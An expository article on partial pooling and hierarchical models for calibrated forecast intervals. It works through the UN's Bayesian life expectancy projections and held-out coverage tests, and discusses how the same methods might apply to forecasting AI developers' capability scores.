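# Partial pooling for calibrated forecast intervals: from national life expectancy to the capabilities of AI developers

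## Partial pooling, forecast intervals and calibration

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating the same kind of quantity in many related units at once, such as exam results in schools or the rise of life expectancy in countries. Each unit's estimate comes partly from its own data and partly from the data of all the others. Demographers use the method to forecast life expectancy for well over a hundred countries, many of them with poor records, and to put a range around each forecast. People who forecast AI face a problem that looks similar. A handful of companies and laboratories ("developers" from here on) release AI models every few months, and testers score them. Forecasting how capable a developer's models will be next year means extrapolating from a short, noisy series of scores.

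A rate of improvement fitted to only a few AI models is noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has released three models at half-year intervals and that its scores scatter around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The fitted slope then has a standard error of about 4.2 points a year. If that slope is 16 points a year, the true rate could easily be 11 or 21. Much of the gap between this developer's fitted rate and a rival's is then luck.

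Averaging all developers and giving each the same rate gets rid of the luck, but also of any real difference between them, and some real differences do seem to exist. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared how each developer's top-rated AI model did in each category of task with what its overall performance would predict. Most of these deviations wander around zero, but 29 of the 104 developer–category pairs kept the same sign in every quarter. (Those are differences in what developers are good at, not in how fast they improve, so the parallel is a loose one.)

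### No pooling, complete pooling and the compromise

Statisticians speak of no pooling when they fit each series separately, and of complete pooling when they give all series the same parameter. *Multilevel linear models*, a chapter of Gelman and Hill's textbook *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, gives a standard illustration of the problems with each. It uses 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from houses in 85 Minnesota counties, some of which have very few measurements. With no pooling, the county with the highest average is Lac Qui Parle, which has two measurements. Averages of small samples vary more, so the counties with the fewest measurements tend to end up at the extremes of the ranking. Complete pooling avoids this by treating all counties as the same, but it therefore cannot identify the counties with high radon.

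Partial pooling adds one assumption. The true county averages scatter around a common mean in a bell curve, and the analyst estimates the centre and width of that curve from the data along with everything else. A statistical model of this kind, in which the parameters of the separate series come from a common distribution that the analyst also estimates, is a hierarchical model. The width of the curve is the between-series spread, written τ: the standard deviation of the true parameter across series. In the simplest case the estimate for series *j* is

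$$\hat\theta_j = B_j\,y_j + (1-B_j)\,\mu, \qquad B_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_j}$$

where $y_j$ is the series' own estimate, $\mu$ is the group mean and $v_j$ is the sampling variance of the own estimate (its standard error squared).

The weight $B$ follows from the usual rule of weighting two noisy readings by the inverse of their variances. The series' own data give one reading, with variance $v$. Membership of the group gives the other, since someone who knew only that would guess $\mu$ and typically be off by about $\tau$. Rescaling the weights $1/v$ and $1/\tau^2$ to add up to one gives $B$ and $1-B$. Statisticians call the resulting pull toward the group mean shrinkage. It is total when $\tau$ is zero, which is complete pooling, and disappears when $\tau$ is enormous, which is no pooling. An analyst who picks either extreme has in effect fixed $\tau$ without looking at the data, and according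 to the textbook the only reason to do that is convenience.

In the radon data, the standard deviation is 0.76 within counties and 0.33 between them, on a logarithmic scale and after adjusting for the floor where radon was measured. The ratio of the two variances is a little over 5, so the average across counties counts as much as about five measurements from a single county. A county with two measurements, like Lac Qui Parle, therefore gets a weight of about 27 percent on its own average, while one with fifty would get about 90 percent.

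### Two developers with the same fitted rate

A second developer has seven releases, with the same half-year spacing and the same scatter of 3 points as the earlier developer with three. Both have a fitted rate of 16 points a year. Across all developers, the mean rate is 10 and τ is 3, and for now we treat both figures as known.

| | Three releases | Seven releases |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate (points a year) | 16 | 16 |
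| Sampling variance *v* | 18 | 1.29 |
| Weight *B* | 9/(9 + 18) = 0.33 | 9/(9 + 1.29) = 0.88 |
| Partially pooled estimate | 12 | 15.25 |
| Standard error before pooling | 4.24 | 1.13 |
| Standard error after pooling | 2.45 | 1.06 |

The two developers have the same fitted rate, but pooling barely changes the estimate for the one with the longer record, because that record supports the claim that the developer really is fast. The shorter record is weak evidence, so pooling removes two thirds of that developer's apparent lead over the average. Almost all of the gain in precision is also in the badly measured series.

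The estimate for the three-release developer depends on τ. It would have been 10.3 if τ had been 1 instead of 3, and 14.9 if τ had been 9. In practice τ is unknown, and a few short series are a poor basis for estimating it.

### Intervals, and how to check them

A forecast interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 80 percent. For the three-release developer, a forecast of the score one year after the latest release has to allow for uncertainty about the rate, uncertainty about the trend's present level, and the scatter of the new score itself. Adding up the variances gives an 80 percent interval of about 9.3 points either side without pooling and 6.5 with it. Pooling narrows this interval by less than it reduces uncertainty about the rate, because it doesn't reduce the scatter of the new score. It also moves the centre of the forecast down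 by six points, so if the assumptions behind the pooling are wrong, the interval is centred in a worse place as well as being narrower.

Checking whether forecast intervals are calibrated requires outcomes. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. Forecasts are calibrated when coverage equals the stated probability over many forecasts, so 80 percent intervals should contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. If 80 percent intervals always contain the outcome, they are too wide and therefore also miscalibrated.

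Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days. These forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates the same idea with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the outcome came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre that changed from round to round. One forecaster knew the current centre. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both passed the usual calibration check, which tests whether outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles of the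 forecast distributions. But the climatological forecaster's 80 percent interval extended 1.8 either side of its centre, compared with 1.3 for the informed forecaster. The informed forecaster's intervals were sharper, meaning narrower, and the paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Complete pooling can fail in the same way as the climatological forecast. If every developer is given the same wide interval around the group average, the intervals might be perfectly calibrated across the group without showing who is ahead.

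Another forecaster in the simulation assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, another always forecasts too low, and the third centers the forecast correctly but gives too wide a range. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel and the calibration check comes out almost perfect. This is more worrying for anyone forecasting several series, because coverage over a whole group can look right while the intervals are wrong for every member. If the leading developer keeps landing above its interval and the slower ones always land inside theirs, overall coverage may still be 80 percent.

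Forecasters usually avoid waiting years for outcomes by running a held-out test. They fit the statistical model to data up to a cut-off date, forecast what came after, and score the forecasts. *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries* (Raftery, Chunn and colleagues, 2013) fitted its model to the years 1950–1995 and forecast the two five-year periods up to 2005 for 158 countries, giving 316 forecasts. Scoring a method on the data used to fit it would prove little, since a line fitted to three points nearly always passes close to them.

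The AI data contain far fewer than 316 forecasts, with only six developers and one held-out score for each. With so few, a method whose 80 percent intervals are perfectly calibrated will capture all six outcomes only about a quarter of the time. A badly overconfident method, whose nominal 80 percent intervals actually cover 50 percent of outcomes, will capture five or six about one time in nine. Both figures assume that the six outcomes are independent, which is optimistic because one new training technique can raise every developer's score at once.

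### Exchangeability

Borrowing from other series makes sense only if they are informative about this one. Exchangeability formalizes this condition. Series are exchangeable when nothing known in advance, apart from their data, would lead one to treat them differently, so shuffling their labels would not change one's expectations. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, presents a refinement of this idea as the basis for hierarchical models that combine information from related settings.

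Many statisticians have found the assumption of exchangeability hard to accept. In 1972 Oscar Kempthorne objected that schools plainly differ and that the records show it. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, replies that Kempthorne took "exchangeable" to mean "identical". Exchangeable schools can differ by any amount, provided nobody can say beforehand in which direction. If somebody can, that knowledge belongs in the statistical model as a predictor. For example, a school's past results could predict its next result, and its estimate would then shrink toward that prediction instead of toward the mean of all schools. The post adds that truly unrelated series will probably lie far apart, which makes the estimate of τ large and the shrinkage very small.

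This is a good answer for 85 counties but a weaker one for AI developers. The safeguard works only as well as the estimate of τ, and we know roughly which developers have the most chips and money before seeing any scores. Treating the richest developer and a small laboratory as exchangeable ignores that information and shrinks the leader's estimate toward those of rivals it is likely to outpace. The standard remedy is to include computing power as a predictor, but six developers provide very little data for estimating its effect.

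A deeper difficulty, raised by a commenter on the same post, is that assuming exchangeability rules out in advance any pattern the analyst did not think of, and no amount of data will reveal it within that statistical model. The remedy is to be ready to drop the model when it forecasts badly, which is another reason for held-out tests.

### The quantities to forecast

Period life expectancy at birth is the average length of life in an imaginary group of people who live their whole lives under the death rates of one period. It summarizes mortality in that period but doesn't predict how long babies born then will live, because death rates will probably change as they age.

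The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, scores AI models on a single scale of general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, by comparing AI models that have taken several of the same ones. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, according to its *FAQ*. The 90 percent intervals that Epoch AI's *Methodology* attaches to the scores describe uncertainty about an existing AI model's capability, so they are not forecast intervals. Old scores can change when new results arrive, so a held-out test that uses today's index without accounting for this would let later information into the data used to make the forecast.

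The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes it as how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI model completes with 50 percent probability. It measures how hard the tasks are, but people often misread it as how long an AI model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by METR's update of November 2026, the time horizon of the best AI models was about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

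No published study appears to have fitted the demographers' design to AI developers on either measure, so the case for doing so has to come from related evidence. At a minimum, partial pooling would need to give central forecasts closer to the outcomes than fitting each developer alone does. A method can do this and still have intervals that are too narrow or too wide, so each developer's 80 percent interval would also need to contain its score 80 percent of the time, for the leader as much as for a small laboratory. The frontier, the best score any developer has reached by a given date, is the number most people want, but it is harder still to forecast because nobody knows beforehand whose score it will be. Shrinkage also lowers the forecast for any developer whose scores have been rising unusually fast, so intervals that are right on average across developers could still be too low for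 the leader.

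## How the life expectancy model learns from other countries

The hierarchical model for life expectancy grew out of an older United Nations (UN) procedure, which Raftery and colleagues describe. The UN had drawn five curves for each sex, from very slow to very fast. Each curve gave the expected rise in life expectancy over the next five years for a country at a given level. The medium curve followed the median of past experience, the fast and slow curves the upper and lower quarter of countries, and the two extreme curves the top and bottom tenth. An analyst looked at how quickly mortality had recently been falling in a country, picked the curve that seemed to match, and followed it forward. This produced a single forecast with no range around it. The UN did publish high and low variants of its population forecasts, but these only added or subtracted half a child per woman and did not change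 death rates.

This method already borrowed from other countries, since all five curves summarized the experience of the whole world. But it allowed only five rates of progress, and the forecast did not reflect any doubt about the analyst's choice of curve. The 2013 model keeps the shape of the UN's curves but lets each country's curve lie anywhere in a continuous range, and uncertainty about where it lies widens the forecast interval.

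Demographers could already produce ranges with Lee and Carter's well-known 1992 method, which summarizes a country's death rates at all ages in one index and assumes that the index drifts at a constant speed. That assumption fails after a few decades, while the UN forecasts to 2100. The method also needs death rates by age for at least three periods, which many developing countries don't have. Only 89 of the 230 countries and areas in the UN's estimates registered deaths well enough to measure mortality by age directly. Raftery and colleagues therefore forecast life expectancy itself rather than death rates by age.

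### The random walk and the gain curve

The model moves in five-year steps. If $\ell_{c,t}$ is life expectancy in country *c* during period *t*, then

$$\ell_{c,t+1} = \ell_{c,t} + g(\ell_{c,t}\mid\theta_c) + \varepsilon_{c,t+1}$$

where $g$ is the expected gain, $\theta_c$ stands for the country's parameters and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The drift is $g$, which pushes life expectancy upward. It is a random walk because every error stays in the level from which the next step starts. A country that loses two years of life expectancy in a war starts its next step two years lower, and the equation has no term that returns it to its old path, although the expected gain may be somewhat different at the lower level.

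The expected gain depends on the current level through a double-logistic function, which is the sum of two S-shaped curves:

$$g(\ell\mid\theta)=\frac{k}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{4.4}{\Delta_2}(\ell-\Delta_1-0.5\Delta_2)\right)}+\frac{z-k}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{4.4}{\Delta_4}(\ell-\Delta_1-\Delta_2-\Delta_3-0.5\Delta_4)\right)}$$

As life expectancy rises, the first term increases from zero to $k$, and the second then cancels most of that increase, leaving $z$. The constant 4.4 lets the four deltas be read as years of life expectancy. The first term reaches a tenth of $k$ at a life expectancy of $\Delta_1$ and nine tenths of $k$ at $\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. After a plateau of length $\Delta_3$, gains fall toward $z$, mostly within the next $\Delta_4$ years. So $k$ is roughly the largest five-year gain a country can expect, and $z$ is the five-year gain that continues indefinitely once life expectancy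 is high.

The UN's medium curve for men had $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_4$ at 15.77, 40.97, 0.21 and 19.82, with $k$ = 2.93 and $z$ = 0.40. With these values, the formula gives the following gains.

| Life expectancy (years) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over five years | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The gain peaks at about 2.4 and never gets to 2.93, because the second term starts to bite before the first has finished climbing.

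Life expectancy rises slowly at low levels because hygiene and better nutrition spread slowly. It then climbs quickly as mass immunization and economic development save large numbers of infants and children. Once a country has made most of those gains, progress slows because the remaining deaths are mainly from heart disease, cancer and ageing, which are harder to prevent. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the methodology report for the current UN forecasts, adds that saving an old person raises the average by fewer years than saving a child.

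### One distribution for 158 countries

Raftery and colleagues fitted the model to men in 158 countries, leaving out those with generalized HIV epidemics. The data run from 1950 to 2005, which makes eleven five-year values per country and ten gains between them. Fitting six parameters to ten noisy gains would be hopeless for most countries. The model therefore treats each country's parameters as draws from bell curves that describe the whole world:

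$$\Delta_i^c\sim N_{[0,100]}(\Delta_i,\sigma_{\Delta_i}^2),\qquad k^c\sim N_{[0,10]}(k,\sigma_k^2),\qquad z^c\sim N_{[0,1.15]}(z,\sigma_z^2)$$

The square brackets show where each bell curve is cut off, for example to prevent negative parameters. Each σ has the same role as τ, the between-series spread. Each of the curve's six features has its own σ, so the model can pool heavily on one feature and lightly on another. If countries differ a lot in their peak gains but very little in their long-run rates, the estimate of $\sigma_k$ should be large and the estimate of $\sigma_z$ small.

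The model allows no such flexibility in the size of the errors. Raftery and colleagues first fitted it with errors of constant size and found that the misses shrank as life expectancy rose. They then fitted a smooth curve $f$ to the sizes of the misses and gave the errors of the final model a standard deviation of $\omega f(\ell)$, where $\omega$ is a single number for the whole world. The error size is therefore completely pooled, so two countries with the same life expectancy get the same error spread, however stable or volatile their histories have been.

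The 13 world-level parameters are six means, six variances and $\omega$. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution for each, meaning a distribution over its plausible values before seeing the data. For the six means, Raftery and colleagues centred the priors on the UN's medium curve and based their widths on the differences among the five UN curves. For the six variances, they used inverse-gamma distributions, a common choice for variances. They set the scale of these by fitting every country separately and measuring how far its parameters lay from the medium curve, so their first guess at how much countries differ came from an analysis without pooling. They treated every value of $\omega$ between 0 and 10 as equally likely. Changing these priors made little difference to the results, as one would expect with 158 countries, but the priors on the variances would matter much more with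 six developers.

The model has 961 unknowns, six parameters for each of 158 countries and 13 for the world, and no formula gives their joint distribution. Raftery and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that sample possible parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data. The algorithm changes one parameter at a time and holds the rest at their current values. To update one of Madagascar's parameters, it combines Madagascar's own gains with the current world distribution. To update the world distribution, it uses the current curves of all the countries. One country's data therefore affects another's estimates only through the world-level parameters. They ran three chains of 100,000 rounds each and checked that the chains had converged.

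To forecast, the software takes one set of parameters from the chains and steps forward from a country's latest life expectancy, adding a random error at every step. Repeating this with many sets of parameters gives many possible futures, and the 80 percent interval at a given date spans the middle 80 percent of them. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the country's curve as well as the random errors.

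### What a country borrows

Men in Madagascar had a life expectancy of 58.5 years in 2005–2010. The country's record shows how quickly life expectancy rose to that level, but not how quickly it rises after reaching 65 or 75. Other countries passed Madagascar's level decades ago, so the data include their later gains. Japan's record since 1950 covers only the upper part of the curve relating gains to life expectancy. The 158 series together cover nearly the whole curve, even though hardly any of them does so alone.

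How much the model relies on other countries' data therefore varies along a country's curve. Madagascar has data for the early part of its curve, and the model gives them substantial weight. But Madagascar has almost no data for the long-run rate $z$, so the estimate of $z$ is close to the world average whatever the true value is.

This makes one of the paper's findings harder to interpret. The estimated long-run rates average 0.84 years per five-year period, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 across countries. Raftery and colleagues conclude that countries' long-run rates are similar. But shrinkage would produce similar estimates anyway for countries that have never been near the long-run stage. The true rates could differ by much more than 0.05, and finding out will take decades more data.

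The model also assumes that the expected gain depends on the level of life expectancy and not on the date. It therefore uses countries that reached 58 in the 1950s to forecast a country that reaches it in 2005, even though medicine changed a lot in between. The same problem would arise with AI developers, probably in a worse form. A laboratory that reaches a given score two years after the leader can use published techniques and cheaper chips that the leader didn't have, so it might improve faster from there than the leader did. For the leader itself, the model would have no data from developers that had already passed its current score.

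Some borrowing between countries happens before the model is fitted. About half of all countries lack death rates by age, so the UN estimates their life expectancy from what it knows about child and adult mortality. It does this using model life tables, which are standard patterns of how death rates vary with age. Part of the regularity across countries may therefore come from the UN's estimation methods. This could make countries look more alike than they are, though it wouldn't make the forecasts wrong.

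### The cap on the long-run rate

The limits on $z$ use knowledge from outside the data set. The lower limit of zero assumes that life expectancy will keep rising, on average, in every country. The upper limit of 1.15 years per five-year period comes from a 2002 study by Oeppen and Vaupel, which tracked the world's highest national life expectancy in each year since the mid-nineteenth century. Among men, this record rose almost linearly, by 1.11 years per five years, and 1.15 is the top of a 99.9 percent confidence interval for the slope. Different countries have held the record over time, so in the long run it should rise at least as fast as life expectancy can in any single country.

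The long-run rate makes a large difference to a forecast to 2100. Over 90 years, a country already at the flat upper end of its curve would gain about 21 years of life expectancy if its rate were at the cap, 15 at the estimated average of 0.84, and 7 at the 0.40 of the UN's old medium curve.

The UN has since lowered the cap. Its current version works in single years, applies the curve to women, and limits $z$ to 0.1326 years per year, or about 0.66 per five years. That is well below the average of 0.84 that Raftery and colleagues estimated for men. The UN Population Division based this cap on a different record, the highest age at which any woman has died in countries such as Sweden and Norway. That age has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970, and average lifespan cannot keep rising faster than maximum lifespan forever. Both caps have a reasonable argument behind them,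 and few countries have enough data at high life expectancies to decide between them, so the far end of the forecast depends heavily on which record the forecaster uses.

### Madagascar and Latvia

Two countries with very different histories show what the model does in practice. The forecasts are for men, with 80 percent intervals in brackets.

| | Madagascar | Latvia |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, 2005–2010 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
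| Median forecast, 2045–2050 | 71.4 (65.5 to 77.8) | 73.2 (68.6 to 76.8) |
| Median forecast, 2095–2100 | 80.4 (72.6 to 88.5) | 80.0 (72.7 to 86.3) |

Madagascar's life expectancy has risen steadily, and its median forecast is close to what the average experience of other countries would suggest. A hand calculation that starts at 58.5 years and follows the UN's old medium curve gives 60.8 after five years, about 63 after ten, and 72.0 by 2045–2050. The model's median for that period is 71.4, and the UN's own forecast at the time was 69.7.

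Madagascar's interval also shows how much recent data can matter. Raftery and colleagues repeated the forecast without the last two five-year periods. The median for 2095–2100 fell to 76.6 and the interval grew to 64.7–87.8, which is 23 years wide instead of 16. (Some of the difference comes from having to forecast ten years further ahead, and the other countries lost their last two periods as well.)

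Male life expectancy in Latvia has been much more erratic. It rose from 62.5 years in 1950 to 66.3 in 1965, then fell to 64.1 over the next 15 years. It recovered, then dropped by 3.8 years between 1985–1990 and 1990–1995, around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. A forecast made at the bottom of that crisis gave an 80 percent interval of 61.1 to 64.4 years for 1995–2000. The interval allowed for a further fall, and the actual value was within it.

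Latvia's interval for 2045–2050 is 8.2 years wide, narrower than Madagascar's 12.3, despite Latvia's past crises. The complete pooling of the errors probably explains much of this, since the error size depends only on the level of life expectancy and Latvia's level is higher. Latvia's past crises can affect the forecast only through its curve, which implies slower gains than the one the UN had been using. Even so, the bottom of Latvia's interval is just 1.3 years above its 2005–2010 level, so the interval includes the possibility of almost no progress in forty years.

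Anyone adapting the model to AI developers would have to decide whether to keep this simplification. If one developer's scores fluctuate and another's rise smoothly, a shared error size makes the intervals too narrow for the first and too wide for the second.

### Forecasting women and men together

The 2013 model handles one sex at a time, and separate forecasts for women and men can drift apart or cross in implausible ways. Raftery, Lalic and Gerland (2014), in *Joint probabilistic projection of female and male life expectancy*, solved this by forecasting women first, because their life expectancy is more stable and better measured, and then forecasting the gap between the sexes. Subtracting the gap gives the forecast for men. With $e_t$ for female life expectancy and $G_t$ for the gap, the fitted equation is

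$$G_t = -0.27 + 0.0056\,e_{1953} + 0.953\,G_{t-1} + 0.0056\,e_t - 0.085\,(e_t-75)_+ + \text{error}$$

where $e_{1953}$ is the country's female life expectancy in 1950–1955 and the term with the plus sign counts only the years above 75. The gap mostly carries over from one period to the next. It tends to widen until female life expectancy reaches 75 and to narrow after that. Above 83 the authors had too little data to support any trend, so there the gap becomes a random walk without drift.

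The errors in this equation come from a *t*-distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a bell curve does. The authors chose it because of cases like Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the gap jumped from 5.3 years to 17.3 during the conflict of the early 1990s and then fell back to 5.4. They also cut the distribution off at the smallest and largest gaps on record, because it otherwise occasionally produced gaps far outside that range.

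All countries share the same coefficients here, so this part of the model uses complete pooling. In Guatemala, for example, the gap had widened from 0.5 years in the early 1950s to 7.0 in 2005–2010 and had not begun to narrow. The UN's forecast held it at 7.1 until 2050. The equation gives 5.2 by 2045–2050, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 6.8, because gaps have narrowed in richer countries whose women live longer. Pooling therefore allows the model to forecast a narrowing that could not be extrapolated from Guatemala's own data. But if Guatemala doesn't follow the other countries and its gap stays at 7.0 years, the gap will fall outside the interval.

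### Present use at the United Nations

The UN adopted the approach quickly. In July 2014 it released its first official probabilistic population forecasts for all countries, as Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2015) report in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*. The forecasts came from hierarchical models of life expectancy and fertility. *Bayesian Projection of Life Expectancy Accounting for the HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (2016) later extended the life expectancy model to the countries that the original had left out. Sevcikova, Raftery and Chunn (2024) provide *bayesLife*, a free package for the statistical language R that also makes forecasts for regions within countries. The cap on $z$ is a setting in the package, and RDocumentation lists 0.653 as one of the preset values.

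The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* covers 237 countries and areas and still uses the double-logistic curve, now in annual steps. The fit excludes data from the COVID-19 years. Forecasts for places with fewer than 90,000 inhabitants use the world distribution, but data from these places don't help estimate it, so their erratic numbers cannot distort other forecasts.

The UN does not always accept the model's forecasts. According to the UN Population Division, forecasts for 56 countries and areas, including Madagascar, were too high, and those for another 24, including Japan, were too low. In some of the 56, child mortality had fallen fast in recent years, and the model extended that pace too far into the future, so that some countries that lag today were forecast to be leaders by 2100. The analysts corrected these forecasts with country-specific limits on four of the model's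 six parameters. They took the limits from the best performers in each region.

So the UN again relies on analysts' judgement for 80 of the 237 places, about a third. The analysts base their corrections on region, which the model does not use. The UN could add region to the model as a predictor, but it makes the corrections by hand instead. The published intervals for those 80 places therefore depend partly on the analysts' limits, and testing the unadjusted model cannot show whether those intervals are calibrated.

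## How demographic intervals performed on held-out years

In the main test of the life expectancy model, Raftery and colleagues withheld the data for 1995–2005. They made 316 forecasts for that period, all for men, and counted how many outcomes fell inside the intervals. The half-width is the distance from the centre of an interval to its edge.

| Stated probability | Average half-width | Outcomes inside the interval |
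|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.66 years | 82.0% |
| 90% | 2.13 years | 89.2% |
| 95% | 2.54 years | 92.1% |

The median forecasts missed by 1.07 years on average. For comparison, a UN analyst used the data up to 1995 to pick one of the five old curves for each country, as the UN would have done at the time. Those forecasts missed by 1.86 years.

With 316 independent forecasts, the coverage of calibrated 80 percent intervals would typically vary by about 2 points by chance, so 82 percent is as good a result as 80. The 95 percent intervals did slightly worse, missing 25 outcomes when about 16 would be expected. But each country contributes two forecasts, and a miss in the first period tends to carry over into the second, so the extra misses are only weak evidence that large surprises are more common than the model's bell curve implies.

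The widths of the intervals also varied sensibly between countries. For 1995–2000, the half-width of the 80 percent interval ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 years. Over the full ten years, it averaged 2.2 years in Africa and 1.3 in North America. The model therefore didn't reach 80 percent coverage by giving every country the same wide interval.

This is a good result for the model, but it is little evidence about whether pooling helps. The UN's old method also used information from other countries, and the paper doesn't compare the model with a version fitted to each country alone. The lower error shows that estimating a country's curve statistically works better than having an analyst choose one of five.

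Raftery and colleagues also checked how often countries overtake one another, because they worried that the model might produce too many changes of rank. Between 1950 and 2005, 4,202 of the 12,403 pairs of countries changed places, or 34 percent. For the next 55 years, the model gives an average probability of 24 percent that a pair will change places, so if anything it may produce too few changes. Only 11 percent of pairs change places in the median forecasts. A ranking based on the medians therefore shows much less overtaking than the model implies, and the same would be true of a ranking of AI developers.

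### Countries with HIV epidemics

The 158 countries exclude the 38 with generalized HIV epidemics, in which the virus has spread through the general population. Raftery and colleagues left these out because AIDS mainly kills young adults and so changes mortality in an unusual way. Excluding them is reasonable when fitting a model of normal progress, but it makes the test easier. A forecaster in 1995 could not have known exactly which countries to set aside.

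In another trial, they added 21 countries where less than 4 percent of people had HIV in 2000–2005. The 80 percent intervals then contained 84 percent of outcomes, and their average half-width rose from 1.7 to 1.9 years. But the researchers still left out the worst-hit countries, and they used infection rates from the forecast period to choose which countries to include.

Godwin and Raftery included all the HIV countries in *Bayesian Projection of Life Expectancy Accounting for the HIV/AIDS Epidemic*. They added one term to the equation for the expected gain, which depends on how much the share of people who have HIV and receive no antiretroviral treatment changed over the previous five years. The effect per percentage point is the same in every country. They also gave HIV countries larger random errors because life expectancy there had been more volatile.

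They fitted both versions to data on women up to 2005 and forecast the next two five-year periods. The table shows the coverage of the 80 percent intervals. The row for other countries was calculated from the remaining two by subtraction.

| | Forecasts | Without the HIV term | With the HIV term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV countries | 69 | 49% | 71% |
| Other countries | 321 | about 90% | about 92% |
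| All countries | 390 | 83% | 88% |

Without the HIV term, the intervals missed half the outcomes in the HIV countries and were too wide almost everywhere else, though their coverage over all countries was 83 percent, close to the intended 80. The model with the HIV term is clearly better. In the HIV countries, it reduced the average error from 3.47 years to 2.29 and raised coverage by 22 points. But its overall coverage is further from 80 percent, so someone who compared the models only on overall coverage would choose the worse one.

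The 95 percent intervals show the same improvement. In a separate test with data up to 2010, the version without the HIV term missed the 2010–2015 outcome in 11 of 29 HIV countries, and the version with it missed one. Some of this improvement comes from allowing for larger errors and some from better-centred forecasts.

Godwin and Raftery could estimate the effect of HIV because the epidemic had already affected dozens of countries for years. A forecaster facing a new kind of shock has no such record. If one AI developer suddenly lost access to chips, for example, its rivals' past scores would be of little help in predicting how far it would fall behind.

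Sharrow, Godwin and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics*, used forecasts of life expectancy to project death rates by age and then population. They tested the projections on 40 countries with generalized HIV epidemics in 2010–2015. The 80 percent intervals contained 75 percent of outcomes for female life expectancy, 69 percent for women's death rates by age, and 97 percent for total population. Coverage differed even though all three quantities came from one set of simulations, so good coverage for one quantity does not guarantee good coverage for another that depends on it. An interval that works for one index of AI capability would need a separate test before anyone converted it into another measure, such as a time horizon.

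### Is it the pooling or the width?

The best comparison with methods that don't pool comes from Li and Raftery (2019), in *Accounting for Smoking in Forecasting Mortality and Life Expectancy*. They fitted five methods to data up to 2000 and forecast three five-year periods in 67 countries with good records of deaths from smoking. Three methods treat each country separately: Lee and Carter's; Lee and Miller's modification of it, which makes the fitted life expectancy match the observed one; and Hyndman and Ullah's, which tracks several patterns of change in death rates instead of one. The other two are hierarchical: bayesLife (the software version of the 2013 model) and Li and Raftery's own model, which forecasts the effects of smoking separately.

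| Method | Men: average error | Men: coverage of 80% intervals | Men: half-width | Women: average error | Women: coverage of 80% intervals | Women: half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 2.04 | 14% | 0.37 | 1.21 | 20% | 0.39 |
| Lee–Miller | 1.54 | 32% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.61 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 2.21 | 19% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 11% | 0.41 |
| bayesLife | 1.27 | 74% | 1.72 | 0.88 | 82% | 1.31 |
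| Smoking model | 0.96 | 74% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 89% | 1.38 |

(Errors and half-widths are in years, and the half-widths are medians.)

The results for women suggest that pooling does not explain the whole difference in coverage. Lee and Miller's method, which does no pooling, was more accurate than bayesLife for women, but its 80 percent intervals covered only 60 percent of outcomes because they were less than half as wide as bayesLife's.

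A rough calculation can separate the effect of wider intervals from that of more accurate forecasts. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and every country gets the median half-width, the average errors in the table imply coverage among men of 33 percent for Lee–Miller and 72 percent for bayesLife, both close to the real figures. Giving the Lee–Miller forecasts bayesLife's wider intervals would raise their coverage to 63 percent, so about three quarters of the improvement comes from width and a quarter from accuracy. For women, the same change would raise Lee–Miller's coverage from 49 percent to 84 percent, slightly above the calculated figure for bayesLife.

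The extra width may itself come partly from pooling, though. bayesLife pools its error size completely, so a country with few past crises gets an interval that reflects crises elsewhere. Intervals fitted to one country at a time can reflect only the shocks that country has already had. An analyst could pool the errors without pooling the rates of progress, or the reverse. None of these studies includes the obvious experiment, which is to fit the 2013 model's curve to each country separately while keeping the shared error size.

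Some evidence suggests that intervals can be improved without data from other countries. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025) sets the width of its intervals by checking forecasts against held-back data, then applies that width to later years. For Australian and Canadian death rates, this gave better coverage than Hyndman and Ullah's standard intervals, which assume a bell curve. The method requires enough history to hold some back, which a developer with three or four releases doesn't have.

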